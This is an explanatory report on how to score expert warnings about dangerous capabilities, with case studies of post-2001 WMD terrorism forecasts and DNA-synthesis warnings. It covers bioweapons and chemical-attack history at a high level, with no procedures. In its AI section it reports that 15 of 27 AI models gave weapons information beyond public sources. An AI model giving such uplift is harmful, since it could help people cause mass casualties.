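# How reliable are expert claims that a dangerous capability is a few years away?

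## What a warning claims and how it can be scored

Experts in biology, computer security and artificial intelligence (AI) have warned many times that a dangerous capability is only a few years away. A dangerous capability is an ability, of people or of an AI system, that would make large-scale harm much easier to cause, such as the ability to make a virus that could start a pandemic or to cripple a country by hacking. Some of these warnings are now old enough to check against what happened. How often they came true, and in what sense, helps show how much weight the next one deserves.

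Governments must decide how to respond to such warnings before anyone knows whether they are right, and they can do harm by acting on a mistaken warning or by ignoring a correct one. Sell and Watson (2013) counted $78.83 billion of US biodefense funding over fourteen fiscal years, including the money proposed for 2014. Much of it also served other purposes, and only 12% of the 2014 budget was for programs aimed solely at biodefense. Congress also set aside $5.6 billion to buy countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Fear of a capability can also lead governments to restrict research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is, roughly, work that makes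 a biological agent more dangerous and could have serious consequences for society. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy defines the forbidden work so broadly that it will impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

### The parts of a warning

A warning that anyone can check has four parts: a capability, the people who will have it, a date and a probability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, published one in November 2026. As Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported, the agency thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks up a victim's computers until the victim pays.)

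The forecast has all four parts, but two honest people could still disagree in 2029 about whether it came true. It doesn't specify how much of the malware's work AI must do for the malware to count as AI-powered, or whether "by 2028" means the first day of that year or the last. The same review also forecasts that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028, which is even harder to score because nobody has said how often counts as "routinely". The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) gives no probability. It describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so people who read only the headline would think the attacks are certain, although the analysts gave odds.

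A more basic confusion is about the kind of event a warning predicts. If a locksmith says that within two years any teenager with a cheap tool will be able to open your front door, that is a capability forecast, a claim that something will be possible by a date. If your neighbor says that within two years a burglar will use such a tool on your house, that is a harm forecast, a claim that a harmful event will happen by a date. The locksmith can be right even if the neighbor is wrong. A third claim, that some burglar nearby will get hold of the tool, falls between these two.

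In an invented example, a locksmith says there is an 80% chance that a new burglary tool will exist within two years. If it exists, there is a 30% chance that a local burglar gets one, and a burglar who has one has a 10% chance of picking your house. The chance that your house is burgled with the tool is then 2.4%, so anyone who takes the 80% as the chance of the burglary is wrong by a factor of more than thirty. Warnings about viruses and hacking have the same structure, and the people who know most about the first probability, such as virologists, often have no special knowledge of the other two. British officials treat the elements separately when they assess attacks for the national risk register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* has them weigh attackers' intent against their capability, and it looks only two years ahead for attacks, compared with five for accidents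 and severe weather.

Scoring a forecast of either kind requires resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which describes a test for AI forecasting systems, gives every yes-or-no question a rule naming the source that determines the answer. Few public warnings come with a comparable rule, and even questions written for scoring can be unclear. One question in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI forecasting system, is whether people would "widely" attribute an infrastructure disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question specifies the size, place and date, but not how many people, or which ones, have to make the attribution. It also covers only harm, so a "no" is very weak evidence about whether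 an AI system could have carried out such an attack.

A warning is a false alarm if the event it predicts does not happen, and an event that happens without adequate warning is a miss. If the locksmith's tool goes on sale and no burglary follows, the harm forecast was a false alarm but the capability forecast was correct. Critics and defenders of the same expert can therefore both be right, because they are scoring different claims.

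### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't show that someone who gave an event a 60% chance was wrong, because their forecast allowed for either result. With enough forecasts, an observer can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen.

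People in security jobs are not naturally good at estimating probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Both errors show overconfidence, but the first is larger, so the officials were especially prone to believe false statements. These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, although the questions about the future showed a similar bias.

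Carefully considered intelligence judgments have a more mixed record. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 Canadian forecasts about the Middle East that found them underconfident. Another study, of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation, found that they were overconfident at first and improved later. The nuclear study is the closest to this report's subject because it concerns a dangerous capability.

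Calibration isn't enough by itself. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a weather forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That 30% is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. A score should also give credit for telling wet days from dry ones.

The usual choice comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions, people now mostly use this form of it:

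$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. (Brier's original adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" both, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice as large.)

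A little algebra shows why shading one's forecast doesn't pay. Suppose you believe the chance is $q$ but announce $p$. Your expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and you can only make this smaller by moving $p$ toward $q$. The leftover term, $q(1-q)$, is the part that no honesty removes, and it depends heavily on how rare the event is. For a coin flip it is 0.25. For an event with a 5% chance it is 0.0475. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cautions for this reason against comparing Brier scores across sets of questions with different base rates. The caution applies with some force to catastrophes. A person who says "probably not this year" about every possible disaster will have an excellent average for as long as things stay quiet, and the average alone won't reveal whether they understood anything.

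### How little one outcome proves

Suppose one expert gives a 60% chance that a certain attack will happen within five years, and another gives 5%. Five years pass without the attack. The first expert's score is $0.60^2 = 0.36$ and the second's is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The first score is 144 times as large, but that alone doesn't show that the first expert's forecast was unfounded.

The outcome favors the second expert but is far from refuting the first. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability the second expert gave to what happened divided by the probability the first gave to it, which here is $0.95/0.40$, or about 2.4. An observer who began by thinking the two experts equally likely to have the better understanding should now favor the second at odds of about 2.4 to 1, a rise in probability from 50% to about 70%.

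If the attack had happened, the ratio would have been $0.60/0.05 = 12$ in the first expert's favor. About three outcomes like this one, with no attack, outweigh a single attack ($2.4^3$ is a bit under 14), provided they come from separate cases. Five experts who read the same briefing and repeat the same warning are closer to one case than to five.

Often the deadline hasn't arrived yet, or two experts have chosen different ones. It then helps to convert a probability $p$ over $n$ years into a constant yearly rate $r$. If the chance is the same every year, the chance that nothing happens for $n$ years is $(1-r)^n$, which has to equal $1-p$. Hence:

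$$r = 1-(1-p)^{1/n}$$

The 60% over five years comes to 16.7% a year. (Dividing 60 by 5 gives 12%, which is too low.) The 5% comes to about 1% a year. Two quiet years are therefore only weak evidence against the worried expert, whose forecast implied a 69% chance of them. They favor the other expert by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

Assuming a constant rate is a tolerable first guess for attacks that could come in any year. It is usually a poor assumption for a capability, because research accumulates, and an expert who says "five years" may well expect almost nothing in the first two. Such an expert should say so at the start, because anyone can claim later that they always expected the capability to come late.

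### Words in place of numbers

Most warnings contain no numbers to put into these formulas, and even people who agree on a warning's wording can mean different odds by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had about 65% in mind, but the official had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

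The British government's remedy is a fixed vocabulary, the Probability Yardstick. The ranges below are from its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the last column shows the result of applying the Brier formula to them.

| Term | Probability | Brier score if the event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | up to 0.0025 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
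| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | 0.90 to 1 |

Two of these terms are easy to misread. An "unlikely" event should still happen about three times in ten, so the word doesn't mean the event can be ignored. A "realistic possibility" has a probability close to 50%, though in ordinary speech the phrase could mean almost anything above zero. The gaps between the ranges are deliberate, because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy (UK Defence Intelligence, 2023). Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound and stable the basis for the judgment is. This distinguishes an 85% based on thin evidence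 from an 85% based on good evidence. The NCSC uses the yardstick for its dated claims about AI and hacking, which makes them easier to score than most.

Readers need the British scale in front of them to know what its "likely" means, because other official scales define the word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel, all reaching well above the British 55–75%. Professionals without a scale disagree even more. According to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The study suggests this may be because some forecasters consider even 10% high for an avalanche. The same could easily be true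 of pandemics. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people, in which readers agreed more about an assessment's meaning when it gave numeric ranges, whether or not it also used words such as "likely".

### Obstacles to fair scoring

Vague wording does the most harm when a warning has no probability word. "Terrorists could do this within a few years" is consistent with any outcome. Kent thought a bare "possible" was justified only to flag something important whose odds nobody can estimate, and that readers stop noticing these flags if they get too many. When the event itself is vague, people will read the forecast generously or strictly after the fact depending on whether they like the expert, so any score depends partly on who reads it.

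A warning can also look wrong because it prompted people to prevent what it predicted. If officials believe it and guard the target, and nothing happens, the forecaster gets a bad score even though the warning was useful. But anyone who made a foolish warning can also say "it didn't happen because we acted", so that claim needs support, such as a plot that police broke up or an attack that failed. In December 2025 somebody attacked Poland's energy grid, and the UK and the EU blamed Russia's security service, the FSB. Constantin reported that, according to the NCSC, 500,000 people could have lost power had the attack worked. A forecast of a blackout would resolve as "no", but the attack is still strong evidence that a hostile state was willing to try.

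This problem affects capability forecasts less, since a vaccine stockpile doesn't stop a laboratory method from working, though a ban on the research might. Forecasters could reduce the problem for harm forecasts by giving two probabilities, one if the government acts and one if it doesn't, but only the probability for what the government actually does can be scored.

People remember the warnings that came true and the ones that failed absurdly, and forget the rest. Suppose twenty experts each warn of a different disaster, and each disaster has an independent 5% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and whoever warned of it will seem to have had unusual foresight. A skeptic can equally make experts look foolish by quoting the most embarrassing of the other warnings. Evaluators can avoid both errors by collecting all forecasts of a given kind,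 including those that gave low odds, before looking at what happened. Nobody kept such a list for most older warnings, and the ones that are still easy to find are probably more dramatic than the rest.

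## Warnings of mass-casualty terrorism after 2001

After September 11, 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would next use a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), a term that usually covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Congress created the nine-member WMD Commission to study the danger. In December 2008, its report *World at Risk* warned that terrorists were "more likely than not" to use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency".

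"More likely than not" means a probability above 50% over the five years, or at least about 13% a year if the risk is the same each year. Mike McConnell, then the Director of National Intelligence, publicly endorsed the forecast.

### Evidence and concessions

The commission worked for six months and interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts. Its members cited Osama bin Laden's statement that obtaining these weapons was a "religious duty", the growing number of groups aligned with al-Qaeda, the global spread of biotechnology, and poor security around many stocks of microbes and nuclear material. This is decent evidence that some terrorists wanted such a weapon and that the ingredients were getting easier to find, but it doesn't explain why the chance should be above 50% rather than, say, 5%. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained the following week that the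 commissioners had written more than 100 pages without trying to show how they arrived at the odds.

In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman*, Graham and Talent (2008) acknowledged to the Senate that officials and experts believed no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. They also said al-Qaeda probably had neither the material nor the expertise for a nuclear weapon. In passages that The Register (2008) quoted, the commissioners accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' abilities were still "rudimentary" and cautioned against exaggerating the threat.

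The commissioners worried that a group could catch up quickly by recruiting scientists from a national weapons program. That could happen, but it takes several steps. Suppose the group has to recruit the right people, build a working weapon with them, and use it before the deadline. Even if each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of completing all three is only 51%. Several groups trying at once would raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but there is little reason to think that any of these steps was 80% likely, given the commissioners' own account of the terrorists' skills.

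### The record of attempts

Terrorists had tried before. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, reviewed their attempts in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited scientists. When its members released the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, they killed 13 people. The cult also tried to make biological weapons and failed.

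In October 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher who worked for the US government. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) points out that the anthrax apparently came from a US biodefense laboratory whose capabilities were far beyond any terrorist's, so the attack is little evidence of what al-Qaeda could do. But the commissioners said they feared a biologist turning to terrorism. Even so, an attack attributed to one of the country's leading specialists killed about a tenth as many people as a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

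From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off bombs meant to spread chlorine. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's successor, Islamic State, had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine devices dozens of times, and between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard agent and loaded it into bombs and rockets, though only at low concentrations. Several other militants tried to make the poison ricin, including men arrested in Britain, Germany and India who never used it on anyone.

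Critics of the 2008 forecast thought this history should have counted for more. The Cato Institute referred readers to Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, for an account of terrorists' failed efforts to develop them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that officials had relied on fictional exercises that made unrealistic assumptions about how diseases behave and left out the difficulty of organizing and carrying out the work. (Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing.) *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) questions the assumption that terrorists want biological weapons for mass killing, because policymakers had rarely analyzed who the attackers might be.

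The critics were right to ask for a base rate, but that rate depends heavily on what counts as an attack, which the commissioners never settled.

### What would have counted

The commissioners studied only biological and nuclear weapons, because those could kill the most people. Nine days after they submitted their report, Graham and Talent told the Senate that the forecast also covered chemical and radiological weapons. The broader forecast was more likely to come true, but they gave the same odds.

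Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, made the forecast sound more modest still. He said it depended on a government estimate in which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Graham's reply to this kind of objection was that the anthrax letters killed only five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. That is a fair reason to care about small attacks. It is not how most people would have understood a warning about weapons of mass destruction. (If intelligence analysts produced the estimate, McConnell's endorsement added little, since he was agreeing with his own staff.)

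On a strict reading, the commissioners' forecast required an attack in which the weapon itself killed hundreds of people or more. Nothing like that happened by the end of 2013, and no terrorist chemical or biological attack in Bergen's history comes close. On a lenient reading, any release of a chemical or biological agent would count, however few people it killed. There were three such episodes in the fourteen years from 1995 to 2008: the sarin, the anthrax and the chlorine bombs. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next five years was about two in three, though the rate is probably too high because the count starts in the year of an attack. The alarming forecast was therefore a bold claim without precedent on the strict reading, but little more than a prediction that the recent past would continue on the lenient one.

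In *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, Mauroni (2014) checked the forecast a few days after its deadline. Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, found no terrorist WMD incident anywhere, only anthrax hoaxes and "a few abortive attempts" with ricin. He did not use the FBI's definition of a WMD, which includes explosives and would have allowed an ordinary terrorist bombing to fulfill the forecast.

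The forecast was a false alarm on both the strict reading and Mauroni's, though one period without such an attack is weak evidence against odds only slightly above even. The outcome was only 1.9 times as likely under a skeptic's 5% forecast as under the commissioners' (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.50). The longer record is stronger evidence. If the yearly risk of an attack with mass deaths had stayed at 13%, the chance of no such attack between the start of 2009 and September 2026 would be under 10%.

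### Whether the warning prevented an attack

The commissioners had said an attack was likely *unless* the world acted decisively, so the absence of an attack would not by itself prove them wrong. If governments acted, the warning may have helped prevent one.

This is hard to argue, because the people who set the condition later said that nobody had met it, at least for the first year. In January 2010, thirteen months into the five years, the WMD Commission (2010) repeated the forecast and graded the US government's response. Graham and Talent announced that the government was not taking the steps needed to protect the country, as beSpacific's *Report Card* records. Three of their 17 grades were F's, including one for rapid response to bioterrorism.

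The grades don't fully settle the matter, because some preventive measure that earned a better grade could have helped. The F for responding to an attack concerns how many people would die, not how likely terrorists are to try. The other two F's, for congressional oversight and for recruiting security staff, also have little direct bearing on a terrorist's chances.

There is also little evidence that later policy prevented attacks. The Obama administration adopted a strategy for countering biological threats in late 2009 and another for monitoring them in 2012. Mauroni thought that officials had merged bioterrorism with natural disease and then neglected it, leaving the country with no viable program against bioterrorism. He had no reason to play down his own field, yet he doubted that sound policy explained the absence of attacks. He allowed that the American campaign against al-Qaeda might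 explain it, but that campaign began years before the commission's warning. He also thought that terrorist groups might never have been very interested, or very capable.

Islamic State offers a rough test of these explanations. It had territory, money and tens of thousands of recruits, and it clearly wanted chemical weapons. Better security at foreign laboratories would not have stopped it from making mustard agent, yet the agent it produced was of poor quality. This suggests that the difficulty of the work was a serious obstacle, although the war the group was fighting at the time probably also made production harder.

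### What experts said when asked for numbers

Other experts shared the commissioners' pessimism. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had already asked experts for probabilities in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). He sent his questions to 132 specialists whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. He left out serving administration officials, recruited from both the right and the left, and included several dozen people abroad. His questions were stricter than the commission's forecast. A biological or chemical attack had to be "major" and cause "numerous fatalities", and a radiological one had to affect a large part of a city.

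| Type of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (by anyone) | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar put the combined risk of any such attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. The five-year figure works out to about 13% a year, the same as the commission's minimum. The two estimates are not independent, because Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, answered Lugar's survey and then sat on the commission. According to the Cato Institute, Allison had predicted in 1995 that there would be nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade, and in 2004 he called it more likely than not within ten years. In 2006 he repeated the forecast, still with a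 ten-year window. Each forecast was conditional on governments failing to change course.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-examined the survey at Johns Hopkins University and could not work out where Lugar's combined figures came from. Someone may have multiplied out the medians as if the four risks were independent, which gives 48% and 67%. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

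Individual answers varied widely around the averages, and for every type of attack the ten-year estimates ranged from 0% to 100%. Fourteen experts put the chance of a major chemical attack within ten years at 5% or less, and fourteen put it at 60% or more. About 16% of the ten-year nuclear answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 1% in each of the neighboring bands. Booker and colleagues suspect that many people wrote 50%, which may have been their way of saying they didn't know. The researchers also estimated that the type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. The rest can't be explained because Lugar didn't collect the experts' reasoning.

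Almost twenty years after the survey, none of the attacks it covered had happened, and Booker and colleagues judged the experts' predictive ability to be poor. That is too harsh on some of them, since a person who gave a nuclear attack a 10% chance in five years expected it not to happen. But the four who gave it a 100% chance within ten years were wrong. The group's forecasts also look worse the longer none of the attacks happens. If their ten-year medians were right and the risks were independent, the probability of a decade without any of the four kinds of attack was about 33%, and the probability of two such decades in a row was about 11%.

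The same experts also forecast how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and their forecasts were further off over longer periods. Their median answers were two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested a weapon in 2006 and no other country had joined by 2025, so the forecasts were too high by one, three and five.

Lugar had said plainly that his survey was not a scientific poll, but most people who used it ignored this. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey and classed only 14 as critical of its methods or results. Of the 94 that quoted its figures, 37 gave an average or median, but only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. A reader of the typical citation would have learned that experts saw a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, but not that their answers ranged from zero, given by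 one expert, to 100%, given by four.

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) consulted 59 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The US government had just paused funding for some influenza research, and Boddie and colleagues argued that nobody could weigh the security risks of such research without first estimating how likely bioweapons were to threaten the country. They called this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". Delphi rounds let experts correct careless answers, which Lugar's single questionnaire did not allow, but the rounds can't make up for the shortage of past attacks to learn from. Even close agreement would therefore not show that the experts were well calibrated.

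### AI and the cost of a false alarm

In September 2026, Bergen called the previous quarter century of such warnings a history of hype. Terrorists had made and used chemical weapons but had killed few people with them, because the barriers to making anything more effective were so high. But he thinks AI and synthetic biology may now lower those barriers. He notes that in August 2026 scientists at Stanford announced 16 new viruses designed by an AI program, none harmful to people. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about these weapons and found that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told a researcher that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction.

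The 2008 commissioners mostly lacked reasons like these to expect the future to differ from the past. But these reasons concern the early steps toward a weapon, and none of them shows how much AI raises a terrorist's chance of finishing one. Measuring that requires trials that compare people working with and without AI. Bergen himself notes that making new viruses still requires special laboratories and that terrorists usually prefer simple methods they know will work, such as guns and vehicles.

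Bergen is less convincing when he says this warning feels different because leaders of the AI industry, not politicians, are raising the alarm. They know more than politicians about what their systems can do, but they have no special knowledge of terrorists and may have interests of their own. Some critics of Lugar's survey made a similar complaint about security experts, whose prominence and funding depend on the threats they describe. Bergen also gives no date or probability, so nobody will be able to score his warning the way they can score the commission's.

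Believing a warning too readily can do far more harm than wasting money, and Bergen's example is the Iraq war. Before September 11, senior officials in the Bush administration had discounted the CIA's warnings about al-Qaeda. Bergen thinks that after missing that threat, they overreacted to later warnings. The anthrax letters, which contained the words "Death to America", seemed to show that foreign terrorists already had biological weapons. The CIA also learned that bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who drew him a sketch of a bomb. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq in the belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda.

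Saddam had no such weapons to give. By Bergen's figures, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The alarm about weapons was the main public case for the war, though not the only cause, since some officials had pushed for attacking Iraq immediately after September 11, before anyone had opened an anthrax letter. The war then brought about a small version of what it was supposed to prevent. Some of Saddam's former officials allied with members of al-Qaeda, and their alliance produced al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group that built the chlorine bombs.

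## Warnings about amateur biology and mail-order DNA

The WMD Commission feared that terrorists would recruit trained biologists. Other experts warned that terrorists might soon not need them, because the tools of biology were becoming cheap enough for a home laboratory. They worried most about DNA synthesis, the building of DNA from chemicals to match a written sequence. A customer can send a sequence to a company online and get the DNA by mail. Scientists have published the sequences of many dangerous viruses, so in principle somebody could rebuild one without a sample.

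Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, social scientists at King's College London, collected many of these warnings in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. One of the earliest came from Rob Carlson, a leader of synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer. He opened a 2003 article with "The advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off", and he thought it "inevitable" that the skills would spread. The article also contained the first Carlson curves, charts of the falling cost and rising productivity of DNA synthesis.

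Few of the warnings came with a date, and several presented a future danger as a present one. China's delegation told other members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, that some individuals could already make the Ebola and smallpox viruses. In 2011 Hillary Clinton, then the US Secretary of State, told the treaty's members that a terrorist could make a crude but effective weapon with cheap equipment and "college-level chemistry and biology". Laurie Garrett, an American biosecurity expert, wrote in 2013 that all the key barriers to making viruses artificially had fallen, "at least on a proof-of-principle basis". That is a large qualification, because a proof of principle shows only that somebody has done it once.

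Four authors from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory, and two other institutions made the most clearly dated forecast in an October 2007 report on governing the technology. They wrote that in ten years "it may be easier to synthesize almost any pathogenic virus than to obtain it" by other means. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, points out that they did not imply that people with only basic training would be among the first to do this. The forecast has a deadline, but it gives no probability beyond "may" and does not specify who would find synthesis easier.

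### Prices and professional milestones

The price of gene synthesis fell greatly in the two decades before 2014, but almost all of the drop came before 2008. After that, the price stayed at about 30 cents per base pair, or letter of the sequence. Anyone who extended the early curve in 2008 would have predicted prices that were too low for at least the next six years. Carlson himself was among those who later explained why there might be too little investment to lower prices much further. Progress in reading DNA was faster. Two other specialists, Kosuri and Church, concluded in a review that scientists were still better at reading DNA than at writing it.

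The stall in prices did not keep amateurs out, though. The virus phiX174, which infects only bacteria, has about 5,400 base pairs, so at 30 cents per base pair its DNA would cost about $1,600, which many hobbyists could afford. If money had been the main obstacle to rebuilding a small virus, that obstacle would have been gone by 2008. Even an accurate price forecast would have been little help in predicting who could do the work.

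Forecasts about professionals were much more accurate. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University made live poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA. Virologists were not very surprised. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the idea to 1981 experiments in which researchers produced poliovirus from DNA copied from the real virus. The 2002 team did not need the real virus, and its leader, Eckard Wimmer, said he meant the study as a warning about terrorism. In 2003, a team at the Venter Institute rebuilt the virus phiX174. In 2005, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people.

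Horsepox was harder to build because its genome is so large, and experts had considered it infeasible to make a virus of its family from synthetic DNA. A team led by the Canadian virologist David Evans succeeded. The news came out in 2017, and the team published the work in January 2018. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which no longer circulates, so the result alarmed people who had counted on the difficulty of synthesis to keep smallpox from returning. It also shows that China's delegation was wrong to say, years earlier, that individuals could already make smallpox.

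The 2007 forecast was about right for trained virologists and for viruses that are extinct or locked away, because most virologists had no other way to get such a virus. Epstein and colleagues think many molecular biologists could have repeated the horsepox work, though Gerald Epstein is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote the forecast with three others. The phrase "almost any virus" was too strong, because the forecast is much more doubtful for viruses that still infect people or animals, which can be obtained in many other ways.

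The US government's 2026 policy on dangerous research bars federal funding for some of these milestones, such as reviving extinct pathogens like the 1918 virus, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

### What amateurs managed

Carlson's home laboratory arrived in a modest form. In May 2008 a group of amateurs in Cambridge, Massachusetts, started DIYbio ("do-it-yourself biology"), a network that had more than 2,000 members worldwide by 2014. Far fewer did experiments regularly, and most of those who did worked in shared community laboratories, not at home.

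The amateurs' experiments were much simpler than those the warnings described. Members of a Manchester group built a machine for copying DNA, which any biology department does routinely, and compared it with commercial models. The hardest part was moving tiny drops of liquid with a hand-held pipette, which the more experienced members said had taken them weeks to learn. The people doing more advanced work in community laboratories were usually trained biologists working in their spare time. Jefferson and colleagues describe no amateur work that comes close to rebuilding a virus, although their account stops in 2014.

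University students had trouble too, even with professors to help them. In 2010, 118 teams from 26 countries entered iGEM, a competition in which undergraduates engineer living cells using a library of standard DNA parts. Many of the parts did not work reliably. One student had hoped to combine computer modeling with some laboratory work, but gave up the lab work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics.

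Community laboratories also have rules. BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, requires everyone who does experiments there to take safety training, whatever their education, and a committee must approve any organism not already on its list. DIYbio has drafted a code of ethics and in 2013 opened a website where amateurs can ask volunteer safety officers questions. The FBI has set up outreach to these groups. All of this depends on people choosing to join. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents found near Las Vegas, where no club's safety committee would have had any say.

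### The argument over skill

Jefferson and colleagues think the warnings rest on five "myths", by which they mean misleading assumptions that are not necessarily false:

1. Synthetic biology is removing the need for skill.
2. Amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge and tools.
3. Cheap mail-order DNA will make it easier for terrorists to create dangerous agents.
4. Synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens.
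5. Terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill huge numbers of people.

Jefferson and colleagues mainly object that the warnings ignore tacit knowledge. Some of this knowledge could be written down but isn't, some is manual skill, and some is spread across a team whose members know different things. The sociologist Kathleen Vogel interviewed the scientists who made poliovirus and found that one crucial step depended on craft skills that their published instructions did not mention. That step was harder than buying the DNA. Jefferson and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which engineers assemble from standard parts by systematic methods, though hardly anyone among the public could build one that flies.

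They are also right that making a virus is not the same as making a weapon. Their best example is Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attacks made nobody ill even though the cult had a well-equipped laboratory.

Two of their other arguments are weaker. They point out that nobody designed the most notorious altered viruses. In 2001, for example, researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Viruses made by accident can still be dangerous, although this is good evidence that scientists could not design pathogens to order. The Soviet weapons program had similar trouble, since its altered bacteria often lost their ability to cause disease.

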